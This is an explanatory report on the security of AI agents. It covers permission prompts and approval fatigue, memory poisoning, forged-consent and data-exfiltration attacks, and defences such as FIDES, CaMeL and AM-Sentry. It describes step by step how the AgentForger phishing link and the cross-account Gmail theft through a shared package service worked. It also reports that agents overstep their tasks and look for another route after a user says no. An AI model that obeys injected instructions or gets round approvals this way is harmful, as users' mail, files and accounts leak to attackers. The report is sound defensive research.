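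Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were under evaluation but not for what. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

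| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding a human check to the classifier would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Shell commands are hard to read, and many people may approve ones they don't understand.

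The testers had less at stake than someone working on their own files, and Anthropic makes the classifier that performed better. The post omits how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. The results may not apply to mail and calendars, where a prompt can show a recipient and a message in ordinary language.

Anthropic's figures from real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

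Users also turn prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

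The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that agents sometimes did more than they were asked to while staying inside the workspace they were allowed to use. Permission to edit a folder doesn't limit the agent to the files the task requires. The study also notes that agents by design look for another route after a user denies a request, so a refusal may stop one action without stopping the agent from pursuing the same goal.

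### Fewer prompts or confirmation of every consequential action

One argument for fewer prompts is that constant prompts lead people to turn them off altogether. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the payroll company Gusto says it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains about having to confirm every routine change to project records in Notion. The user always approves these changes and asks for options such as a 30-minute permission for bulk updates.

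But an automated check can misjudge an irreversible action. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were built to find its weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Classifiers also vary between vendors. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to make 720 injection attempts on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

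A user can also have information that no classifier has. In OpenAI's test with Atlas, almost anyone who saw the resignation letter before it went out would have stopped it. Anthropic advises users of its browser extension to watch it closely, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

"Consequential" covers many actions. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending any message and creating, editing or deleting any file. If an assistant that handles mail and documents all day asked for confirmation each time, users would again get so many prompts that they stop reading them.

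This evidence suggests that software should screen routine actions, and that people should see a prompt when the action is hard to reverse and the prompt shows something they can judge, though this approach hasn't been tested. Anthropic's experiment measured people who saw many prompts, and their low catch rate early in a session suggests that showing fewer prompts wouldn't be enough unless each one was also easier to understand.

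Some researchers hope to predict users' decisions instead. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked 203 people in the United States about hypothetical situations with a personal assistant, to help design systems that manage permissions automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against learning from past approvals, because a long run of them may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system trained on those approvals could learn to grant the same permissions a tired user would.

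Asking users before the work begins avoids some of this pressure. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants set standing rules before an assistant took 18 actions over a simulated day. The assistant then followed the rules automatically or used them to decide when to ask. These rules spare the user many interruptions, but the user has to anticipate what could go wrong.

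### Consent to memory

These prompts don't necessarily cover memory. ChatGPT's app permissions are separate from its memory settings, so even "Always ask" controls only when ChatGPT reads from an app, not whether it later saves what it read. Users generally consent to memory by leaving one setting on, and the assistant then selects what to store.

The help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic answer the main questions about individual memories as follows:

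| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user hear about a write? | The page describes no notice for each write | A notice appears for sensitive topics, which Claude saves only if the user has opted in; the page describes none for other topics |
| Can the user see the source? | Sometimes, in a list below a response | The user can read each topic, but the page describes no link to its source |
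| Can the user delete the memory? | Yes, though the same information may remain in chats, files or connected apps | Yes, by deleting the topic |
| Does deleting the original chat delete the memory? | Not necessarily | No |

Users can most easily catch a poisoned memory when the assistant saves it, so the lack of a notice at that point matters. They still know which email or page was open, and can ask why a supplier's message led to a new rule about payments. Weeks later, the same entry may look like something they once told the assistant.

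Some controls also do less than their names suggest. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source. The memory summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, so a user who finds nothing wrong in it can't be sure that memory is clean. When an administrator turns off Claude's memory for an organisation, existing entries remain. Members can't view or delete them while memory is off, and Claude can use them again if the administrator turns it back on.

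Deleting a memory doesn't undo what the assistant already did because of it, such as sending an email or writing a document based on a false fact. Later memories may also repeat the false fact, as Yang and colleagues found. Neither help page describes a way to list everything a deleted memory influenced.

When users are about to open a stranger's file, it is easier to keep the assistant from saving a memory than to undo one afterward. Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat before the first message, and ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories unless the user later saves the chat.

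### Forged consent

Even careful users can't refuse a task that software or a link starts without asking them. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome by faking a click. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version of Claude's extension and confirmed the flaw.

After LayerX reported an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic stopped outside software from giving its browser extension arbitrary instructions and limited it to nine fixed tasks. Three of those read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. Clicking a particular button on claude.ai starts a task, but the extension didn't check the browser's flag for whether a user or a script made the click. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore add the button and click it.

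In the default mode at the time, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 for people who had switched on "Act without asking" (now called "Skip all approvals"), because the task then ran silently. Automatic approval might not help much, because its classifier compares Claude's actions with the user's request, and the fake click supplies that request.

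Manifold also found that the extension's side panel started without permission checks if its web address contained a certain setting. Only Claude's own extension could create that address, so attackers could not use it directly, but another bug could have allowed them to.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic then closed the first report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the second because the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The relevant code was unchanged in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and no patch was available by 14 July.

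An extension can fake the user's approval as well as the request. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes an attack on Claude Dispatch, which lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop application. An extension with control of claude.ai could submit instructions as the user and click "Allow" on the prompts that followed. Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar package, so Weizman sent a reassuring message in the user's name, and Claude then installed it. The package only opened Calculator, but the attack showed that an extension could run code outside the browser, even on a different computer signed in to the same account.

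Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted it as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. When Weizman published the attack on 4 November, he wrote that it would remain exploitable until then. He also says the same attack works through two other features that let the web control a local agent, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions.

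A phishing link could go further and create a new agent with its approvals already switched off. Zenity Labs calls this attack AgentForger. It targeted ChatGPT's workspace agents, which can use services such as Outlook and Slack and run on a schedule. The victim had to be logged in, have access to workspace agents and have connected at least one account. After one click on the link:

1. ChatGPT opened its agent builder and submitted the attacker's instructions, which were part of the link.
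2. The builder created an agent and attached accounts the victim had already connected, so no consent screen appeared.
3. It changed Outlook's setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
4. It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
5. It started a preview, which ran the agent on the victim's real accounts.

The agent then checked the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker, followed the instructions in them, and emailed back the results. The attacker could give it new tasks without another click, much as a poisoned memory can keep an attack going after the session ends.

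Zenity Labs reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity Labs traces the attack to two weaknesses in the builder, which ran instructions from a link without asking the user and let ordinary text change approval settings. Zenity Labs doesn't explain in its account what OpenAI changed, so it is unclear whether the fix covers both.

An agent can also approve access without the user's consent. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies browser agents that read injected text on a page and then press the approval button on a consent screen that no person sees, granting access the user never mentioned in the task. Claude's rule that granting authorizations always needs explicit permission is aimed at this kind of action, but it can work only if the software recognises that the button grants access.

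### What a trustworthy confirmation would need

A confirmation prompt must describe the real action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes that other defences assume it does, although earlier research showed that attackers can make the description false. If the model writes the description, hostile text in its context can influence the wording. The application should therefore build the prompt from the tool call and show the account, the recipient and any amount or attachment. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult.

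The system then has to verify that a person approved that exact action. Checking the browser's flag for real clicks would have stopped Manifold's attack, but a browser agent can produce clicks that carry the flag too. A prompt in a separate window or on the user's phone, where neither the agent nor a web page can press the button, gives better evidence. The approval should be valid once, and only for the values the user saw, so the agent can't change the recipient afterwards. Neither a link nor the agent should be able to change the approval settings.

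Users asked to approve an action need enough information to notice a mistake. Suppose an assistant has saved a false address for a contact named Dana from an attacker's email. An approval prompt that shows only Dana's name hides the attack, and showing the full address helps only if the user remembers the old one. A better prompt would show that the address is new, that it came from an email last week and that it differs from the one in the user's contacts. To show this, the assistant must have recorded the address's source when it saved it.

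## How sites, sessions and data can be kept apart

Isolation limits the damage from an injected instruction that both the model and the user miss. A browser can keep the agent away from some sites, a session can run without the tools or connections an attack needs, and software can track where each piece of data came from and restrict its use.

### Browsing while logged out or in a separate profile

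The simplest way to protect accounts from a browser agent is to give it a browser that isn't signed in to them. A site then treats the agent as an anonymous visitor. This would have stopped the attack on Comet, because the agent would have found only login pages at Perplexity and Gmail.

OpenAI's retired Atlas browser had a logged-out mode, and the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its state separate from the user's Chrome profile. Chrome's auto browse feature works in the signed-in browser.

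A logged-out agent can read a supplier's public website or compare prices, but it can't answer mail or order from the user's shopping account. It can still leak anything in its context, such as the user's request, a retrieved memory or the result of a connector call. Logging out of Gmail in the browser doesn't disconnect a Gmail connector.

A separate browser profile partly isolates the agent. It has its own cookies, so the user can sign the agent in to a shop but not a bank. A hostile page can then make the agent misuse only the shop account. The profile also has its own extensions, which would have helped against the fake clicks that Manifold Security reported in Claude for Chrome, because that attack needed another extension in the same browser.

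Logins build up in a separate profile over time, as they can in the cloud browser of ChatGPT's Work mode. After a few months of varied tasks, the profile could hold nearly as many logins as the user's own browser, and every later task could use them unless the user clears them.

### Chrome's limits on sites

Google lets Chrome's agent use logged-in sites but tries to restrict which ones it can use for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the design Agent Origin Sets. It extends the idea of the same-origin policy to agents. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists:

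- Read-only origins, whose content Chrome may show to the model.
- Read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

When Chrome's planning model tries to open a site that isn't on a list, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This second model doesn't see web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. If the site passes this check, Chrome adds its origin to the list and opens the page. Chrome runs the same check when a page itself redirects the agent, and it hides embedded frames, such as advertisements, that come from unrelated origins. To prevent leaks like ShadowLeak's, a fixed rule also requires any web address the model generates to be a known, public one.

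With these limits, an agent summarising a Reddit page has no reason to open Gmail, and Chrome should block it from doing so even if the user is signed in. Reddit could stay on the read-only list, which would stop the agent from posting the stolen code as a reply.

Google hadn't built all of this at launch. Parker says that in December 2025 Chrome tracked only the read-writable list while Google studied how the limits affected real tasks. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the immediate task, but didn't mention a read-only list. So it is unclear whether Chrome can yet let an agent read a site without also letting it act there.

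Origin limits don't help much when a task needs Gmail, because the attacker's email, the user's private mail and the send button are all on the same origin. Chrome then depends on its other protections. A model called the User Alignment Critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal, again without seeing the page. A classifier checks every page for injected instructions, and the agent is meant to pause before it sends a message or makes a payment. The critic, the classifier and the model that decides which sites are relevant can all be wrong. If the last of these is too strict, it blocks sites the task needs.

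Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate for these protections. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a serious breach of them.

### Separate conversations

An assistant can also handle tasks in separate context windows, so text it reads during one task doesn't influence another. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents that makes this separation explicit. Its "fork" command copies the conversation for a subtask and discards the copy afterwards, and "clear" empties the conversation.

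Suppose an agent reads three suppliers' quotes, each in its own fork. An instruction hidden in one quote can't affect how the agent reads the other two. But the main conversation still receives an answer from each fork, and the attacker may have influenced one of those answers.

Users can partly separate tasks by starting a new chat for each one. They then have to explain the background again, and persistent memory can still bring hostile text into the new chat.

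### Limits on outgoing connections

ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) described a way around that restriction. A single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge. A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured, could do the same.

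The attack used DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address for a website's name, in a technique called DNS tunnelling. The sender puts data in the name being looked up, and a server the attacker controls receives the lookup. Blocking ordinary web connections doesn't stop this if lookups still go through. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the problem itself and had fully deployed a fix on 20 February.

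### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a setting, announced in February 2026, that turns off many of the features an attacker could use to send data out. Willison (2026) reported in June that it was rolling out to personal accounts, including free ones, and thought it looked "really good".

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page updated in early December 2026, lists the restrictions. ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so it doesn't contact a live site that could record the request. Deep Research and agent mode are off. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and users can't let code written in Canvas, its editing workspace, access the network. Lockdown Mode would affect the attacks described earlier in different ways:

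| Attack | Likely effect of Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Zenity's image link, which carried API keys out of Google Drive | Closes this exit where ChatGPT stops displaying images in ordinary answers |
| ShadowLeak, which used Deep Research to send out mail data | Stops it, because Deep Research is off |
| A false medical history in memory | None, because memory still works |
| A hidden instruction that makes a summary wrong | None, because ChatGPT still reads cached pages and uploaded files |
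| An email to a stranger through a connector | Depends on the account type and, in a managed workspace, on the administrator |

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it doesn't turn off every app, and administrators choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable untrusted apps or any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see. It rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk because an attack could still obtain private data from the app and send it out by another route.

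The mode severely limits ChatGPT as an agent. Search results may be out of date or missing, and features such as Finances in ChatGPT stop working. OpenAI says the mode is meant for people and organisations with sensitive data, not for everyone. Users can turn it off for a single chat, but they may do so for the tasks that combine private data with text from strangers.

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it prevents all data theft. The help page gives no test results.

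### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

A container that can't reach the internet may still share an internal service with other containers. On 8 September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research published an attack that used such a service to pass a victim's Gmail data to another ChatGPT account.

Code often needs software packages, such as Python libraries. OpenAI didn't want containers to fetch these from the internet, so it supplied them through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package storage program. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't contact each other, but they all used this service. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) explains that a container's credentials also let it attach text to a stored package and read text that other containers had attached. Check Point called the result a "shared clipboard".

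The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's conversation. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), there were three ways to do this. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. The attacker didn't need a password or a server of their own. In the demonstration, the victim had also connected Gmail. The attack then worked like this:

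1. From a container in their own account, the attacker attached a command to a stored package.
2. The victim sent ChatGPT an ordinary message about something else.
3. Because of the planted instruction, ChatGPT also read the attacker's command from the package service.
4. ChatGPT searched the victim's Gmail through the connector and attached the results to a package, in several pieces if they were long.
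5. The attacker's container read the pieces and put them back together.

The victim saw a normal answer to their question. The only sign of the attack was a "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the victim had no chance to refuse. The attacker could do only what the victim's session could do, but a session with more connectors could have exposed files in Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub.

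OpenAI closed the channel by shutting down the Artifactory installation, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* repeats Check Point's warning that other AI platforms may have the same design. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that Check Point traces a later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the same internal service.

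A monitor that watched only for connections to the internet would have missed this theft, since the data stayed inside OpenAI's systems until it reached the attacker's account. Data couldn't have passed between accounts through the service if containers had been able to read packages but not attach anything to them, or if each account had used a separate copy of the service. Shutting down the service doesn't stop a planted instruction from making ChatGPT search a mailbox. To guard against that, eSecurity Planet recommends the "Always ask" setting for connected apps.

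### How labels restrict untrusted data

Separating whole sites or sessions is too coarse for some tasks. For example, an assistant that writes to a colleague about a supplier's email has to use the supplier's text and the user's account together. Information-flow control allows this by labeling each piece of data and checking the labels before the assistant acts.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label in FIDES, a system they developed at Microsoft. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, then only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

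{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

Two rules then determine whether a tool call can go ahead. The integrity rule allows an action with real consequences only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision to take it. The confidentiality rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

A system can require both rules or just one of them. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the command shell that agents use to run programs. It explains that if either rule is enough, the assistant can send data to someone who isn't on the list, but only when no attacker could have influenced the decision. A user could therefore ask the assistant to share a private email with a new colleague, but a hostile email couldn't make the assistant share it.

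### One request through FIDES

In one of the examples from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a named person on Slack. Any of the emails could contain an injected instruction. FIDES handles the request as follows:

1. The planner, the model that chooses the actions, calls the tool that reads email. FIDES labels the text of the emails untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planner sees the variable's name but not the text.
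2. The planner asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. This model reads the emails but has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The planner writes a call to send a Slack message. It takes the recipient from the user's request and gives the name of the summary variable as the message.
4. FIDES checks the labels. The action and the recipient are trusted. The message isn't, but the policy allows untrusted text there, so FIDES inserts the summary and sends it.

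If an email contains an instruction to send the mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything, and the planner never receives the instruction. At most, the quarantined model can write a false or empty summary, which the policy doesn't prevent from reaching the recipient.

If the user had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address was in the latest email, the recipient would have come from untrusted text, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would have blocked the message. The same policy would stop the contract from going to Dana's false address if the address still had its untrusted label when the assistant used it.

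Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose an action. For example, a user may ask the assistant to create a calendar event if any of their emails proposes a meeting. The quarantined model can answer the planner only with "true" or "false". If the answer is "true", the quarantined model extracts the details and FIDES passes them to the calendar tool. An attacker can still cause a false event with misleading details, but a one-word answer cannot carry an instruction to do something else. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their benchmark tests.

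### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. The figures below are for GPT-4o, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| System | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
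| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Label checks alone stopped every attack but made the ordinary agent far less useful, because once it read one untrusted email, all its later decisions counted as untrusted. FIDES avoids part of this loss by keeping untrusted text in variables. With the checks on, it completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. Without the checks, the ordinary agent completed 84%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may use the variables better.

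AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and concluded that none was real. Some of the cases they excluded across all the systems were attacks that had changed the wording of a text without breaking a rule.

The labels in this test also favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were based on where hostile text could appear. A real assistant has to label fields without that information, and if it labels a stranger's text as trusted, the text will pass the integrity check.

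### How CaMeL differs

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. Its planner uses only the user's request to write the whole plan in advance as a short Python program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an interpreter runs this program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks them against a policy before each tool call. Untrusted text can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

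*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at a comparable level of task performance. Later tests show that the cost depends heavily on whether the policies are on. In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent they had built in their own language. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each combination three times:

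| System and model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL's totals are lower because some of its runs didn't finish. The completion rates are uncertain too, since 37.5% is only six tasks out of 16.

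Most of the protection here came from fixing the plan before the agent read anything hostile. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. Policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. TypeGuard, another system with information-flow policies, had a similar drop. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL with policies completed 7.

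Randori avoids much of this loss through endorsement. Before it reads any outside data, the planner can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable for a particular use. If the user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the planner can endorse those details in advance. But attackers can exploit endorsement. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked it to make a payment according to a text file, which the attacker had replaced with a false payment request. Because the user had told the agent to trust the file, no label could reveal the fraud. When Garby and colleagues turned endorsement off, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks.

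### Where labels get lost

Labels protect data only as long as the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's tracking fails. In one, a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich and changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the note keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. In another, CaMeL reruns a failed program in a loop outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit of secret information, and enough repetitions could reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues designed a language to prevent such errors and verified with a proof checker that it does.

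Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The main agent's planner never saw the instruction, because CaMeL kept it inside a variable. But the main agent inserted that variable into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

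In a wider test with five models, such attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the agents send instructions separately from untrusted values, which kept their labels. This reduced the rate to 0.0%. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss was small with the strongest models. All these tests ran without CaMeL's policies, so they measure only whether attackers could change what the agents did, not whether the policies would have stopped private data from leaving.

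Memory creates a similar boundary between sessions, because an assistant may save a sentence from a stranger's email without its label.

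## How memory can be checked when it is written and when it is used

If an assistant saves a false address for Dana from a stranger's email, several controls could still prevent the contract from going there. They work at different points in the entry's life:

| Point | Control | Possible effect on Dana's new address |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | A policy on what the assistant may save | The assistant doesn't save it |
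| Saving | A provenance label, which records where an entry came from | The entry is marked as coming from an outsider's email |
| Storage | Expiry | The entry disappears after a set time unless the user confirms it |
| Retrieval | Limits on which tasks may load it | The assistant may put it in a draft but not send mail to it |
| Retrieval | Screening | The assistant ignores it because it contradicts the user's contacts |
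| After discovery | Deletion and repair | The entry disappears, along with any summaries that repeat it |

### AM-Sentry's saving policies and retrieval screen

Torres and colleagues designed AM-Sentry to stop their GhostWriter attack. It has three saving policies (S1, S2 and S3) and a retrieval screen that can be on or off, which makes six configurations.

Under S1, a language model judges only whether an entry is likely to be useful later, yes or no. A convincing false address looks useful, so S1 offers little protection against one.

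Under S2, the model gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

- usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability
- vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

S2 saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The suggested scores for origin include 1.0 for the user's own statement, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email. With the suggested scores, the vulnerability test works out like this:

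| Entry | Type | Origin | Vulnerability | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an untrusted email | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| Instruction in a client's email | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Workflow in an untrusted email | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Contact details in an untrusted email | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Fact in an untrusted email | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 | Yes |

Dana's false address passes easily. It would also pass the usefulness test, even with a reliability score of zero, if the model rated it essential for future work.

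S3 scores each entry on a checklist of seven items, where a high score means safe. It rejects any entry that scores below 0.6 for vulnerability, which covers the entry's potential to change the agent's behaviour. Otherwise, it calculates a weighted total from the other six items. Sensitivity and source together make up 60% of the weight, and the remaining 40% is for four items: whether the entry contradicts other memories, gives instructions, can be verified and has a clear future use. S3 rejects the entry if the total is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that hostile text influenced the first model.

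The retrieval screen uses a language model to compare each retrieved entry with the user's request. It drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted outside source. It also drops entries that contain directives, though it can keep a directive from a trusted source.

### What AM-Sentry stopped and what it cost

Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry on GhostWriter's false facts and polite requests. Without a defence, agents stored about 98% of them. The rows without a screen show the share of hostile entries that agents stored, while the rows with a screen show the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour.

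| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Stored about 97% with GPT, about 80% with DeepSeek and nearly all with Gemini | Blocked many hostile and harmless entries alike |
| S2 | Stored as few as 71% with GPT and 70–84% with Gemini; little change with DeepSeek | Blocked fewer entries of both kinds than S1 |
| S3 | Stored 15% on average | Stored 77% |
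| S1 or S2 with the screen | Much better protection than the policy alone, at a similar level for both | Similar pattern |
| S3 with the screen | Under 12% of attacks succeeded on average | 20% succeeded on average |

S3 worked well with the three stronger models, but Llama handled S3's long checklist poorly, and the screen had to compensate. The rows don't show how much the screen adds to S3 with the stronger models, because they measure different things.

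To measure usefulness, the researchers asked agents about a simulated working week in which some facts changed, and had them carry out tasks based on it. A-Mem's score for how closely its answers matched a reference generally fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under S3 or with the screen. When another model graded the answers, the agent sometimes scored higher with S2 than without a policy. Llama lost more because it blocked so many harmless memories, and ExpeL tended to become less useful as the policies grew stricter.

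The five sample events in the paper, which include a room change and a rescheduled meeting, all come from inside the user's company. The usefulness scores may therefore reveal little about true updates from outsiders, which S3 is more likely to reject. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and didn't test against an attacker who knew about AM-Sentry.

### The MemPoison benchmark

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested more defences on a larger set of attacks. They began with 100 situations from areas such as coding, office work and web assistance, and varied each one by difficulty and route into memory to produce 12,760 draft cases. Automatic filters and selection reduced these to 2,575, and human review and repair left 1,227.

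The cases have three levels of difficulty:

- **L1:** One record contains the harmful claim, such as a false server address.
- **L2:** Several records each look harmless but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.
- **L3:** A record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

Each case runs twice with the same final request, once with only harmless background in memory and once with the hostile records added. *Clean accuracy* is the share of responses in the harmless runs that match the correct answer. The *behavioural corruption rate* is the share of responses in the poisoned runs that match the attacker's goal. A program classifies the responses by comparing words. In a sample that people also labelled, it agreed with them on 97.9% of the responses that were clearly correct or clearly poisoned.

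The team used ten models as agents, with three kinds of memory and no defences:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corruption rate | Through user input | Through tool results | Through other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.17% | 63.59% | 59.40% | 67.08% | 64.53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.21% | 61.41% | 58.58% | 64.25% | 61.00% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.28% | 64.20% | 62.05% | 64.82% | 67.32% |
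| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 92.10% | 56.96% | 52.98% | 59.37% | 59.89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.92% | 61.44% | 60.05% | 62.19% | 62.82% |
| GLM4-32B | 94.83% | 65.10% | 68.08% | 63.63% | 62.20% |
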